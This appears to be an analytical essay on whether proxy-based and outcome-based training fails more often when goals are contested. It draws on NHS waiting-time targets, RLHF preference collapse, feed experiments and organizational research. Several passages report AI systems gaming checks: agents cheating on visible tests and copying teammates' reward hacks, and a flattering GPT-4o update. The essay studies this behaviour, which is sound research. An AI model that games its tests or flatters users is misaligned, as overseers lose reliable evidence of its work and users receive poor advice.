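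This repair didn't require any new agreement about who deserved help, but the choice of label still depended partly on what the user valued. A third version predicted avoidable costs, such as those of emergency visits, and 21% of its highest-risk group were Black. An insurer that mainly wanted to save money might reasonably prefer that version, and a doctor might prefer the one based on illness, but both would probably reject the original.

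### Ambulance and waiting-time targets in England

In the early 2000s, the British government set strict targets for the National Health Service in England and published ratings of how well each organization met them. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and emergency departments had to deal with nearly all patients within four hours. People disagree about how much to spend on health care, but almost everyone wants ambulances to reach heart attack patients quickly.

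*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) found both real improvement and gaming. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in 2004. But some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Some ambulance services recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just inside the eight-minute limit. The share of emergency calls that services classed as life-threatening also ranged from under 10% to over 50%, which made their figures hard to compare.

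The worst example came from an eye hospital in Bristol. It met its target for new patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost some of their vision over two years as a result. The multitask model predicts this kind of neglect when a manager rewards only one of two important jobs. It can happen even if everyone thinks follow-up care is important.

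Kelman and Friedman (2009) looked for such harms more systematically in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, using data on the emergency departments of 155 hospital trusts. Waiting times fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence that hospitals had achieved this by neglecting work that the target didn't measure or by making their figures look better than they were.

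The two studies conflict less than they might seem to. Bevan and Hood collected examples from several parts of the health service, while Kelman and Friedman tested for patterns across hospitals under one target. A few dishonest hospitals might not affect a national average, and some tricks might not show up in the data. But Kelman and Friedman's results are a good reason not to assume that every target does more harm than good. Pressure on an imperfect proxy can produce large gains, as it did for fourth-grade math under No Child Left Behind.

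### What agreement changes

These cases refute the strongest version of the hypothesis, that outcome-based training fails only when the goal is contested. The boat, the legal model and the health software all failed by standards that people on every side would accept, as did the Chicago teachers who changed their students' answers and the medical models that earned points from careless graders. But the cases don't refute the weaker claim that training fails more often when the goal is contested. Most of them are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often rewards for agreed goals fail.

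The cases also fit the idea that agreement makes a failure easier to recognize and repair. Rajan found that 61.9% of the new tests an AI model wrote to catch bad fixes would have rejected the correct fix too. Each task had a reference fix, so he could discard those tests. In a later run, his method produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. A reference answer could not have settled the dispute over COMPAS in the same way.

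Part of that advantage comes from having something to check against, which agreement alone doesn't provide. Everyone agrees that eye patients shouldn't go blind, but the waiting-time figures in Bristol didn't show that patients were going blind.

Recognizing a failure also doesn't always stop it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 AI agents that could see one another's work. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else do it. Of the agents that had seen a teammate get away with cheating, 94% did the same. Even when an AI reviewer had caught and rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. Hiding rejected work from other agents might help more than labeling it, because in networks of 256 agents, 44% of those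 with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

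## Do contested values become harder to change once a system optimizes for them?

Developers could repair many failures on agreed goals once they noticed them. According to the lock-in claim, failures on contested goals are harder to repair, because a system that optimizes for one side's version of a goal makes that version harder to replace.

People use "lock-in" to mean at least three things. The first is that an official measure has outlived the reasons for it. American states must still test reading and math in the same grades as in 2002, for example, but that doesn't show that parents care more about reading than they did then. The second is that a system produces less variety than it used to. A chatbot that once gave several answers to the care home question might now give only one, while its users still disagree as much as before. The third is that people's values have changed and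 stayed changed, which is the closest of the three to value lock-in.

Optimizing for the same measure over time might narrow what a system produces, and that narrower output might eventually change what people value, but each of these steps needs its own evidence.

### Why a target might stick

Some predictions change what they predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that expects a customer to default on a loan, so it charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely.

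Suppose that 20% of a group of customers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and that for every 10 percentage points of predicted risk, the bank raises the rate enough to cause another 2 points of defaults. If the bank's model predicts 20%, then 24% default. The bank retrains the model on these results, so it predicts 24%, and 24.8% default. With further retraining, the predictions settle at 25%, which matches the share of customers who default.

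Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it helped create produces the same model. The bank sees accurate predictions and no sign of a problem, although a fifth of the defaults wouldn't have happened at the ordinary rate. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable point if the measure of error is well behaved and outcomes don't react too sharply to predictions. The stable model is then close to the most accurate one, but an accurate model can still lead to bad results. In one of their examples, the most accurate model makes more extreme predictions than the stable one, because extreme predictions push people toward outcomes that are easier to predict.

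This can happen without disagreement, since everyone knows what a default is. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. For example, a forecast of burglaries on one street may bring police who deter the burglars.

A target might also stick because a system collects no data on the options it doesn't choose. If a judge jails a defendant, the court records can't show whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released. If a feed never shows people polite posts from their political opponents, the company can't tell whether users would have liked those posts.

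People also come to depend on a measure. Bail companies opposed California's Proposition 25 because their income depended on cash bail, though they were defending an older system against a risk-assessment tool. Most established practices have beneficiaries, whether or not anyone disputes the goal.

The mechanism most specific to contested goals is the lack of an agreed test for errors. When an eye hospital's patients lost their sight because of delayed appointments, nobody could argue that the waiting-time target was working as intended. But if a school replaces civics lessons with math, a parent who values civics has no test result that an employer would have to accept as proof of a mistake, and supporters of the current target can always reply that it is working as intended.

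### How retraining can enlarge a majority

Training can exaggerate a majority even if the reward model describes people's preferences perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace this to the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Suppose there are two possible answers. Let m be the share of the time that the starting model gives the first one, and p the share of people who prefer it. With the penalty at a standard strength, the trained model gives the first answer with a share of

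m · p / (m · p + (1 − m) · (1 − p)).

If the starting model gives both answers equally often, m is 0.5 and the result is p, so the model matches people's preferences. If the starting model leans toward the majority's answer, the majority in effect counts twice. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, a model that never gave an answer before training never gives it afterward, however many people prefer it.

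For an invented example, suppose that 60% of people think the daughter's health should come first in the care home question. A chatbot trained on what people write expresses this view 60% of the time, and 60% of people prefer answers that express it. Both m and p are then equal to the view's share, s, and retraining turns s into

s² / (s² + (1 − s)²).

With s at 0.6, this is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. Suppose people gradually adopt the chatbot's balance of views, and the developer trains the next version on their new writing and new preferences. The share rises to 84%, then to 96% after another round. After three rounds, a view that 40% of people initially held has almost disappeared, although nobody has offered a new argument against it.

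The example makes the strong assumption that people's opinions follow the chatbot's. But even if nobody changes their mind and p stays at 60%, retraining the same model three times raises the share to 69%, 77% and then 84%. A chatbot's answers can therefore become much narrower while the public stays equally divided, so narrow answers are weak evidence that values have changed.

A signal from outside the loop can stop the drift. Suppose that half of the data in each round comes from new surveys of people who have never used the chatbot, 60% of whom still hold the majority view. The new share is then

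0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × s² / (s² + (1 − s)²),

which rises from 60% to 65% and then 68%, and eventually settles at 75%. If surveys supply 80% of the data, it settles at about 63%.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for models that learn from their own output. The image generator Midjourney, for instance, offers four pictures for each request. Users pick one to enlarge, and the chosen pictures can end up in training data for later models. If developers retrained only on these choices, each round would make the output more popular and less varied, until only the most popular kind of picture remained. Adding real data in every round keeps the model within a limited distance of that data, though it still drifts toward what people pick.

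Some variety can survive even without fresh data. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulates 100 authors who write with the help of a language model. In the simulation, variety fell faster and further when a shared model kept learning from the authors' new text, but then leveled off. With personalized models, the final variety was three times as high when the updates used each author's own feedback as when they used everyone's.

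On a question of fact, events can provide the outside signal. If 96% of a chatbot's answers say that a bridge is safe and the bridge collapses, the collapse shows that the majority answer was wrong. No such event could refute the view that the father's wishes should come first. A survey can measure what people think about it, but people may disagree about whom to survey, and once everyone has used the chatbot for years, their survey answers are no longer independent of it.

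### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues built a more detailed model of this loop. In it, a group of people estimate an unknown number, each using their own imperfect measurements. An AI combines their estimates and tells everyone the result. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own estimate. They therefore count their own evidence twice and become too confident. Their overconfident estimates then go into the AI's next answer, which spreads the overconfidence to everyone else.

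Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person's estimate and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. With N − 1 people and one AI, the outcome depends on whether

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1.

If so, the group is certain not to settle on the true number, even though new measurements keep arriving. Otherwise, it converges on the truth. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to cause the failure. But a large group won't necessarily fail, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

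This model is about false beliefs, not contested values. The failure it describes is settling on a number other than the true one, and there is no true number for how much a father's wishes should count. Double counting could still make people overestimate how many others share their values. But the model doesn't show that this would lead them to adopt the majority's values, or that they would be wrong to.

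Double counting may also be correctable. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to consider where each report came from. After eight rounds of repetition, their confidence had drifted about 90% less than that of models with ordinary training. However, the questions had right answers, and the models received each report's history, which people rarely provide in ordinary conversations.

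Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with political questions, such as whether people will remember the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. A language model played 100 people, with starting opinions taken from Reddit, and the authority they consulted. On all four topics, opinions became more alike and ended near one extreme. On the Ginsburg question, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

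Because these topics are contested, the simulations test the hypothesis more directly than the equations do. But no real people took part, and language models imitate changes of opinion poorly. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK who read Reddit comments on three topics. The models were neutral too often, and they changed their views more often than people did, but by less each time. Pohl and colleagues concluded that such simulations are unreliable unless they start from realistic opinions. Qiu and colleagues' simulation started from real opinions, but the model wrote the later ones.

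Groups that include people may also behave differently from groups of models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on revising stories in which AI-only groups lost variety, while mixed groups balanced variety and creativity better. But it also cites evidence that talking to AI can amplify people's small initial biases.

### Did new versions of ChatGPT narrow what people talked about?

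Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages, arranged them in a tree with related concepts close together, and measured how spread out the concepts were. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

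If chatbots narrow people's ideas and each new version learns from those ideas, the variety of ideas should start to fall faster when a new version arrives. The results for this prediction were mixed.

| Test | Change in variety |
|---|---|
| Value-laden concepts over the year, GPT-4 | Fell |
| Value-laden concepts over the year, GPT-3.5 | Rose |
| Trend in value-laden concepts at three version changes | Turned downward each time |
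| Effect of version changes on heavy users, six measures | Negative on all six, but significant on only two |

Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops happened. Several explanations don't involve a feedback loop:

- A new version may be better at certain tasks, so that people use it more for those and less for other things.
- Different people may have started or stopped using the site. The analysis of heavy users controls for this, but there the effect on the main measure was not quite significant (p = 0.07).
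- Something else may have happened around the same time, such as an exam season or a big news story. With only three version changes, one or two coincidences would matter a lot.

It is also unclear whether the new versions had learned from these conversations. Qiu and colleagues assume that they learned from similar ones. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also only loosely related to their values. Someone who stops asking about religion and starts asking about spreadsheets may be just as religious as before.

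The results also provide little evidence that contested topics narrow more than others. In conversations with GPT-3.5, the variety of concepts overall fell over the year, while the variety of value-laden concepts rose.

Nobody seems to have replicated the drops using other conversations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run better, randomized tests on their own chatbots. For example, a company could delay a new version for a random half of its users and compare the two groups' messages.

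### Opinions that outlasted a feed setting

The best evidence that a system can lastingly change people's views comes from the experiment on X. Switching on the ranked feed shifted some people's opinions, but switching it off for others didn't shift theirs back.

The accounts that people kept following may explain part of this. Gauthier and colleagues report that among people who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those assigned to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who kept the chronological feed. As a result, the chronological feeds of those assigned to the ranked feed would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts, so someone who tried the ranking and then turned it off would still have seen many of those posts.

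But the experiment didn't follow anyone through both changes, and the two groups may have differed in unmeasured ways, although adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences didn't remove the asymmetry. The results suggest that undoing a change to a feed may not undo its effects, but they can't show that anyone's values became hard to revise. Party loyalties didn't change, and people can unfollow an account in seconds. People would presumably also keep following cooking accounts that the ranking had recommended, so the mechanism doesn't depend on values being contested.

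### Mathematics narrows too

If only contested goals led to narrower output, models trained on math problems should keep their variety. In fact, RLVR often reduces it.

The reward in RLVR usually depends only on whether an answer is correct. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that a model's score under this objective doesn't depend on how it divides its probability among correct answers. If a problem has two valid solutions, a model that always gives the same one scores as high as a model that gives each half the time.

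Chance then pushes the model toward one of them. Suppose that the model uses both methods equally often and training takes eight samples. The samples split four to four only 27% of the time. In the other cases, one method appears more often, gets more reinforcement and becomes more likely to appear in the next batch. If the two methods have probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change in the logarithm of π₁/π₂ at each step is

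η · A · K · (π₁ − π₂),

where K is the number of samples, A is the credit that each correct sample gets and η is the learning rate. The wider the gap, the faster it grows. A method whose probability has fallen to 1% appears in only about 8% of batches of eight. When it doesn't appear, it gets no reinforcement even though it is correct, so it is unlikely to recover. This is the same lack of data on untried options that affects courts and feeds, but without any disagreement about the goal.

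Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, measured how longer training affected a model's performance on two sets of difficult math problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, the share of problems that the model solved on a single attempt barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%. The share that it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues argue that the model still learned something new, because it became able to solve some problems that it had never solved before training. But it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

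Developers can counteract this kind of narrowing by changing the training formula, so it isn't locked in, but they have to want to change it. Lochab and colleagues added a penalty for favoring some correct answers over others, which raised success within 64 attempts on one competition test by up to 10 percentage points while keeping single-attempt accuracy competitive. Xiao and colleagues changed the penalty used in RLHF and brought models 29% to 41% closer to the proportions of people's preferences.

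Answers to contested questions may still lose more variety than answers to other questions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares versions of Olmo 3, an open language model, on 15 tasks. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. A version trained for step-by-step reasoning lost 62% of the original model's variety on average, but 78% on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics.

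However, the same version lost 79% of its variety on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and has right answers. Its answers to PRISM prompts still contradicted one another, so Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had lost points of view or only ways of expressing them. Outcome-based training wasn't the main cause of the loss. Most of it came before reinforcement learning, when the model learned to imitate answers written by two other models. Versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept 93% of the original variety on average, though they were much less accurate on some tasks.

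Even an equal loss of variety might do more harm on contested questions. A student who always gets the same valid proof still has a valid proof, but a woman who always gets the same advice about her father may never see the view she would have found most convincing.

### How long did it take to revise each target?

If disputes over a target make it harder to change, we would expect people to take longer to revise contested targets than uncontested ones after a documented failure. The cases in feeds, schools, courts, chatbots and health care allow a rough comparison.

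| Target | Failure documented | Revision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's reward signals | April 2025 | OpenAI restored the earlier version | Days |
| Medical cost as a measure of need | 2019 | The same study tested a better label | No delay before a tested repair |
| Facebook's extra weight for angry reactions | Between 2017 and 2020 | Facebook cut the weight to zero by September 2020 | Under 4 years |
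| Schools' proficiency rate | 2007 to 2010 | Congress replaced the law in December 2015 | 5 to 9 years |
| Rearrest as a proxy for crime | 2016 | Officials changed formulas and cutoffs more than the label | 10 years so far |

The targets in schools and courts lasted longest, and their goals are heavily disputed, which is consistent with the lock-in claim. But how long each target lasted also matches how many people had to agree to change it. OpenAI and Facebook could each change their own formula, while a new school law had to pass Congress, and no single body controls the risk tools that American courts use. Facebook's feed serves a highly contested goal, yet the company revised its weights faster than Congress revised the target for schools.

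Measurement also matters. The medical researchers could easily build a better label because they had records of patients' illnesses. Courts have no complete record of crimes to use in place of arrests, so rearrest might have remained the label even if everyone agreed on what justice is.

Several reversals are evidence against lock-in. California's voters rejected a bail system based on risk tools, Illinois limited what judges could do with the scores, and Massachusetts voters dropped the state test as a graduation requirement. In Kentucky, judges drifted back toward their earlier habits even while the risk tool was in use.

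Disagreement may have helped cause some of these reversals. A disputed target has opponents who collect evidence against it and campaign to remove it, whereas hardly anyone campaigns against the QWERTY keyboard. In schools, yearly testing in reading and math has lasted longest, and almost everyone wants children to learn those subjects. That is closer to an agreed goal persisting than to one side's values winning.

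Five cases are too few to settle the matter. Suppose that GPT-4o's flattery and the medical software count as failures on agreed goals, and the other three as failures on contested ones. If contestedness made no difference to the speed of revision, there would still be a 10% chance that the two agreed cases were revised fastest. GPT-4o's goal was arguably contested too, and moving it to the contested group would weaken the pattern further.

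The times also depend on the starting date. Klein and colleagues documented inflated test scores in Texas in 2000, before the federal law existed, and counting from then would make the delay in schools about 15 years. The table includes only failures that somebody noticed, so it would omit a system that had entrenched one side's values so thoroughly that nobody looked for a problem.

A fairer comparison would look at many targets with the same owner. For example, a platform that records every change to its ranking formula could compare how long disputed and undisputed weights lasted after its staff reported a problem. This would avoid comparing a company with a legislature, but the company would still have to publish the records.

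## Does contestedness predict failure better than difficulty of measurement does?

The targets in schools and courts that took longest to revise serve goals that are both contested and hard to measure, so we can't easily tell which property explains the delay. Most of the evidence for the misspecification claim has the same weakness. We would see much the same record if poor measurement caused the failures and disputes merely tended to arise in the same places.

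### Getting what we can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that measurement is the problem. Suppose someone wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many messages and keep the ones that work, because they soon find out whether Bob is persuaded. But they can't use trial and error to help Bob figure out whether a vote for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly observe whether the help was any good.

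Christiano similarly writes that it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live good lives. He expects machine learning to widen this gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies for whatever raises the score. A police force judged on complaints might at first reduce them by doing its job better, but eventually by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

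None of this requires disagreement about goals. Bob is one person with one idea of a good society, and almost everyone would rather have less crime than fewer crime reports. If Christiano is right, engagement-trained feeds, test-driven schools and rearrest-based court tools would have gone wrong even if everyone had agreed on their purpose.

Christiano's argument explains some other failures less well. In OpenAI's boat-racing game, anyone could see whether the boat finished the race, but the agent failed because the game gave points for something else. The commenter Carl Shulman doubted that the gradual decline Christiano describes would last, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo things like click-maximizing feeds. Christiano agrees that people will be able to improve their proxies for a while, but thinks this will eventually become too complicated for human reasoning.

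### Pressure and stakes

Optimization pressure could also explain the pattern. A feed's ranking constantly adapts to what users click on, and that kind of pressure tends to widen the gap between proxy and goal whether or not anyone disputes the goal.

High stakes are another possible explanation. People argue most about things that matter to them, so contested goals will often have high stakes, and high stakes give people a reason to game a measure. In Chicago, cheating rose in classrooms with many low-achieving students after the city attached heavier penalties to its test. People presumably disagreed about the purpose of schools as much before the change as after it, so the penalties are the better explanation.

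Optimization pressure and high stakes don't always occur together. The boat-racing agent was under heavy pressure, but nothing was at stake. A court tool's score can affect whether someone goes to jail, but it is under little pressure because defendants can do little to change it. Since both systems failed, neither pressure nor high stakes is necessary for failure.

### How a false correlation arises

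In a hypothetical set of 20 domains, ten are hard to measure and ten are easy. Training fails 80% of the time in the hard domains and 30% of the time in the easy ones, whether or not people dispute the goal. But people dispute the goal in eight of the hard domains and only two of the easy ones.

| | Hard to measure (80% fail) | Easy to measure (30% fail) | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten contested domains | 8 | 2 | 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3 = 7 |
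| Ten agreed domains | 2 | 8 | 2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.3 = 4 |

Contested domains fail 70% of the time and agreed ones 40%, so someone who knew only which goals were contested could predict failure fairly well. The prediction would be useful, but resolving a dispute wouldn't prevent any failures. Comparing domains only with others that are similarly hard to measure would show that contestedness had no effect of its own.

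But the same table could have a different cause. Suppose that six of the eight hard, contested domains are hard to measure only because the dispute led officials to choose crude measures that were easy to defend. Without the dispute, those six would have failed 30% of the time instead of 80%, which would prevent 6 × 0.5 = 3 failures. The contested domains would then fail 40% of the time, the same as the agreed ones. Disputes would therefore cause the entire difference, but comparing hard contested domains with hard agreed ones would still suggest that disputes have no effect.

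To tell whether contestedness or difficulty of measurement better predicts failure, researchers would have to rate each domain by the best measure available, not the one people chose.

### Sorting the cases

The table below sorts the main cases by the goal involved. Some systems appear more than once because they serve several goals.

| | Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Finishing a boat race; working software; right answers in math and law; prompt hospital treatment; finding the sickest patients | Accurate medical answers; chatbot replies that help users in the long run; predicting who will commit a crime |
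| Contested | Which error rates a court tool should equalize; how much civics knowledge should count compared with math | A feed that is good for society; what schools are for; just bail and sentencing decisions; good advice on moral dilemmas |

Several of these placements are debatable:

- **Software.** A short test suite misses many bugs, but more tests or a careful reviewer can usually find them, so measuring success is fairly easy.
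- **The sickest patients.** Researchers built a better label from records that already existed. But people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses, so the records understate their illnesses, and this case could arguably go in the other column.
- **Hospital treatment.** The Bristol eye hospital's managers could have counted the patients who lost vision while waiting for follow-up appointments. No target required it, but that doesn't make it hard to measure.
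- **Chatbot replies.** This is the goal that OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update missed. People differ in how much warmth they want, but few would defend praise for a terrible plan.
- **Court tools.** These involve three goals. Nearly everyone wants accurate predictions of crime, but arrest records can't fully check them. The same records are enough to calculate any of the proposed error rates for rearrest, so the dispute over which to equalize isn't about measurement. Justice as a whole is contested and hard to measure.
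- **Civics.** This entry covers only what students know about government, which a test can measure fairly well. Forming good citizens belongs to the wider dispute over what schools are for.

Contested goals that are easy to measure are the most useful for testing the hypothesis, but there are only two such entries, and each is a single design choice within a larger system. In both cases, some people lost something they valued, but there is little sign of a failure that people on every side would recognize, which counts slightly against the hypothesis. There are also few agreed goals that are hard to measure, and the evidence on medical answers comes mainly from one set of training experiments.

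Whoever splits systems into separate goals also has a lot of freedom in how to do it. If courts and schools each counted as one case, the cell for contested goals that are easy to measure would be empty. The table can't provide failure rates, since most of the cases are there because something went wrong.

A few comparisons hold more things constant. Twitter's ranking served users worse on political tweets than on others, although the same formula ranked both. Training on moral dilemmas raised rubric scores about as much when the question named a moral theory as when it didn't. On medical questions, training helped more where professionals had agreed on the criteria, but only with some methods. These results are mixed, and in each comparison the cases may have differed in measurability as well as agreement.

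### Research on organizations

Organization researchers have separated disagreement about goals from other difficulties since at least 1959. That year, James Thompson and Arthur Tuden classified decisions by whether people agree about which outcomes they want and whether they agree about what would cause them. People who agree about both can calculate an answer. If they agree only about the outcomes, they have to rely on judgment, and if they agree only about the causes, they have to compromise. If they agree about neither, they need inspiration.

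Nutt (2002), in *Making Strategic Choices*, tested a later version of this scheme on strategic decisions in the United States and Canada. Decisions were more likely to succeed when managers used the method the scheme prescribed, but they used a different one in nearly six in ten cases. This suggests that decisions with contested goals can succeed, and that the risk comes from calculating an answer when people should be bargaining. But good managers may be better both at choosing a method and at everything else, so the method may not have caused the success.

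Thompson and Tuden's second factor was knowledge of causes, not measurability. Hofstede (1981), in *Management Control of Public and Not-for-Profit Activities*, included both. He asked four questions about an activity:

1. Are its objectives unambiguous?
2. Can managers measure its outputs?
3. Do they know what effect their interventions will have?
4. Does the activity repeat?

If all four answers are yes, managers can use routine control, which works like a thermostat. Outcome-based training is closer to what Hofstede calls trial-and-error control, where nobody knows in advance what will work, but the activity repeats often enough to learn from the results. Trial-and-error control still requires clear objectives and either measurable outputs or an acceptable substitute. Without such a measure, managers must rely on judgment. If the objectives are ambiguous, control becomes political and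 depends on power and negotiation.

Hofstede considered ambiguous objectives the most crucial of the four problems, but ambiguity is broader than contestedness. One of his examples is a prison with a contested goal, where the director wants security, the psychiatrists want to rehabilitate inmates, and the higher authorities want to save money. In another, everyone wants to reduce unemployment, and the dispute is over the factual question of whether a program will do it.

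He also pointed out that organizations can settle an ambiguity at the top, so the objective looks clear to everyone lower down. A developer who writes a rubric for moral advice does something similar.

Some of Hofstede's examples separate contestedness from difficulty of measurement better than others. A planning and budgeting system that began in the early 1960s under US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later spread to other public bodies. It required them to plan around measurable outputs, and most observers considered it a failure. But many of those bodies had both ambiguous objectives and unmeasurable outputs, so either could have caused the failure.

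Management by objectives is a better test. A manager and an employee agree on some objectives, and the manager later judges the employee's results against them. According to Hofstede, this seems to work only where people can measure the results unambiguously. Where they can't, the manager and employee tend to disagree about how well the employee did, even if they agreed on the objectives. This supports Christiano's side, since agreement on the goal wasn't enough.

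Clear objectives and good measurements weren't always enough to prevent failure. Hofstede describes a sales office where all the salesmen sat at their desks at the end of each month because the company wouldn't pay car expenses above the budget. Expenses fell, but so did sales and profits. He also strongly advises against tying pay to how results compare with the budget, because budget targets are always somewhat arbitrary.

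### Goal ambiguity in US agencies

Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, tested some of these ideas by measuring four kinds of goal ambiguity and comparing them with federal employees' answers to a 2000 survey. They used the answers to rate each agency on managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and work quality. Jung (2009), a dissertation that builds on this work, describes how Chun and Rainey measured ambiguity in 115 agencies.

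| Kind of ambiguity | How they measured it | Relationship with the four ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | Share of performance indicators that are subjective or count workload instead of results | Lower on all four |
| Directive | Pages of agency rules for each page of legislation | Lower on all four |
| Priority | Number of long-term and annual goals | Lower on managerial effectiveness only |
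| Mission | How hard the mission statement is to read | Higher on managerial effectiveness and customer service |

Evaluative ambiguity is close to difficulty of measurement. Priority ambiguity is the closest to contestedness, because an agency with many goals has more to argue about when weighting them. Evaluative ambiguity was related to all four ratings and priority ambiguity to only one, which favors difficulty of measurement as the explanation.

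But that evidence is weak. The number of goals an agency has doesn't measure disagreement about them, since staff can agree on how to rank 20 goals or argue bitterly over two. The ratings are employees' opinions of their own agencies, not records of failure, and a badly run agency might choose vague indicators to hide its problems. The pattern of significant results also doesn't establish that evaluative ambiguity had a larger effect than priority ambiguity.

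In a companion paper, Chun and Rainey found that ambiguity was related to competing demands on an agency. If those demands led agencies to choose vaguer indicators, disputes were partly responsible for the poor measurement. In that case, as in the second version of the 20-domain example, comparing only equally measurable agencies would hide the effect of disagreement.

According to Jung, almost no empirical study before Chun and Rainey's had supported the theory that ambiguous goals distinguish public organizations. In surveys, government managers had rated their goals as clear about as often as business managers did. Jung's study covered 767 federal programs and used new measures, such as the share of a program's objectives that concern outputs instead of outcomes. For example, a job center might count the training sessions it holds instead of the people who find work. Programs with more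 ambiguous goals got lower scores from the government's budget office. But the scores and the information about goals came from the same assessment, so some programs may have scored well partly because they had stated clear targets.

*Goal Ambiguity, Management, and Performance in U.S. Nursing Homes*, a later study, found that good management tended to improve service less when administrators reported very ambiguous goals and many important priorities. This again measures ambiguity and the number of goals, not disagreement. Meier, Favero and O'Toole (2013), in *Goal ambiguity and performance*, studied agreement among employees, which is closer to contestedness. But that measure leaves out the people an organization serves, who may be the ones who disagree.

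### Which failures people notice

Contested fields attract journalists, campaigners and researchers, which can make them look worse than they are. Suppose there are 100 systems with contested goals and 100 with agreed ones, and 30% of each group fail. If investigators examine 80 of the contested systems and 20 of the agreed ones, they will find about 24 failures in the first group and 6 in the second, so systems with contested goals will seem to fail four times as often.

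Dividing by the number of systems examined would correct this if investigators chose systems at random, but they usually don't. For example, a reporter looks into a court tool after hearing that something is wrong with it. Jung cites an earlier complaint that biased case selection has been a persistent problem in research on how governments carry out policies.

Lee (2006), in *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*, treats the attention an agency gets from outside political bodies as a separate variable to measure. With a similar measure, researchers could compare systems with contested goals to systems with agreed goals that had received about the same amount of scrutiny.

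Poor measurement has the opposite effect, because it can hide failures. Suppose 60% of systems with hard-to-measure goals fail but people notice only half of those failures, while 30% of systems with easy-to-measure goals fail and people notice all of them. The known failure rate would be 30% for both, and measurability would seem not to matter. Software may look especially bad for the same reason, because developers can record every file a coding model opens, but nobody keeps a similar record of how social media feeds affect friendships.

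Successes also get less attention than failures. A ranking formula that pleases its users for ten years is unlikely to become a case study. This makes failure look more common than it is, but it biases the comparison between contested and agreed goals only if their successes go unreported at different rates.

### A study that could separate the factors

A better survey would start from systems not chosen for their failures, such as a random sample of the scoring formulas that companies and public agencies use. Independent judges would rate each goal before learning how the system had performed. One group would rate how much informed people with the same facts disagree about the goal, and another would rate how good the best available measure was when designers chose the proxy. Others would rate the stakes and the optimization pressure. Separate groups matter because a judge who considers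 a goal contested might assume it is also hard to measure.

People who hadn't seen these ratings would then look for failures, spending the same amount of time on each system. They would judge every case by the same four criteria: whether every group would prefer an available alternative, whether average benefit fell, whether the system missed its designers' stated aim, and whether a group with no say suffered a large loss.

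Researchers would need roughly 90 systems with contested goals and 90 with agreed goals to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 50% and 70%. They would need more if they also wanted to compare systems whose goals are similarly hard to measure. There are too few broad fields, such as schools and courts, for a sample of this size, but there are thousands of individual formulas.

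A training experiment could test cause and effect more directly. Suppose researchers train a model to write bus timetables for a simulated city, where they can calculate every passenger's wait exactly. Some people care most about the average wait, while others, who don't want anyone stranded, care most about the longest wait. They can agree on the figures and still prefer different timetables, so the goal is contested but easy to measure.

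The researchers would recruit 100 people of each kind and train one model on the votes of each group. They would train a third model on the votes of 50 people from each group. Every model would start from the same settings and learn from the same number of votes for the same number of steps. The researchers would then repeat all three runs with voters who see misleading figures, such as ones that leave out passengers at small stops. The error in the figures should be systematic because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many votes.

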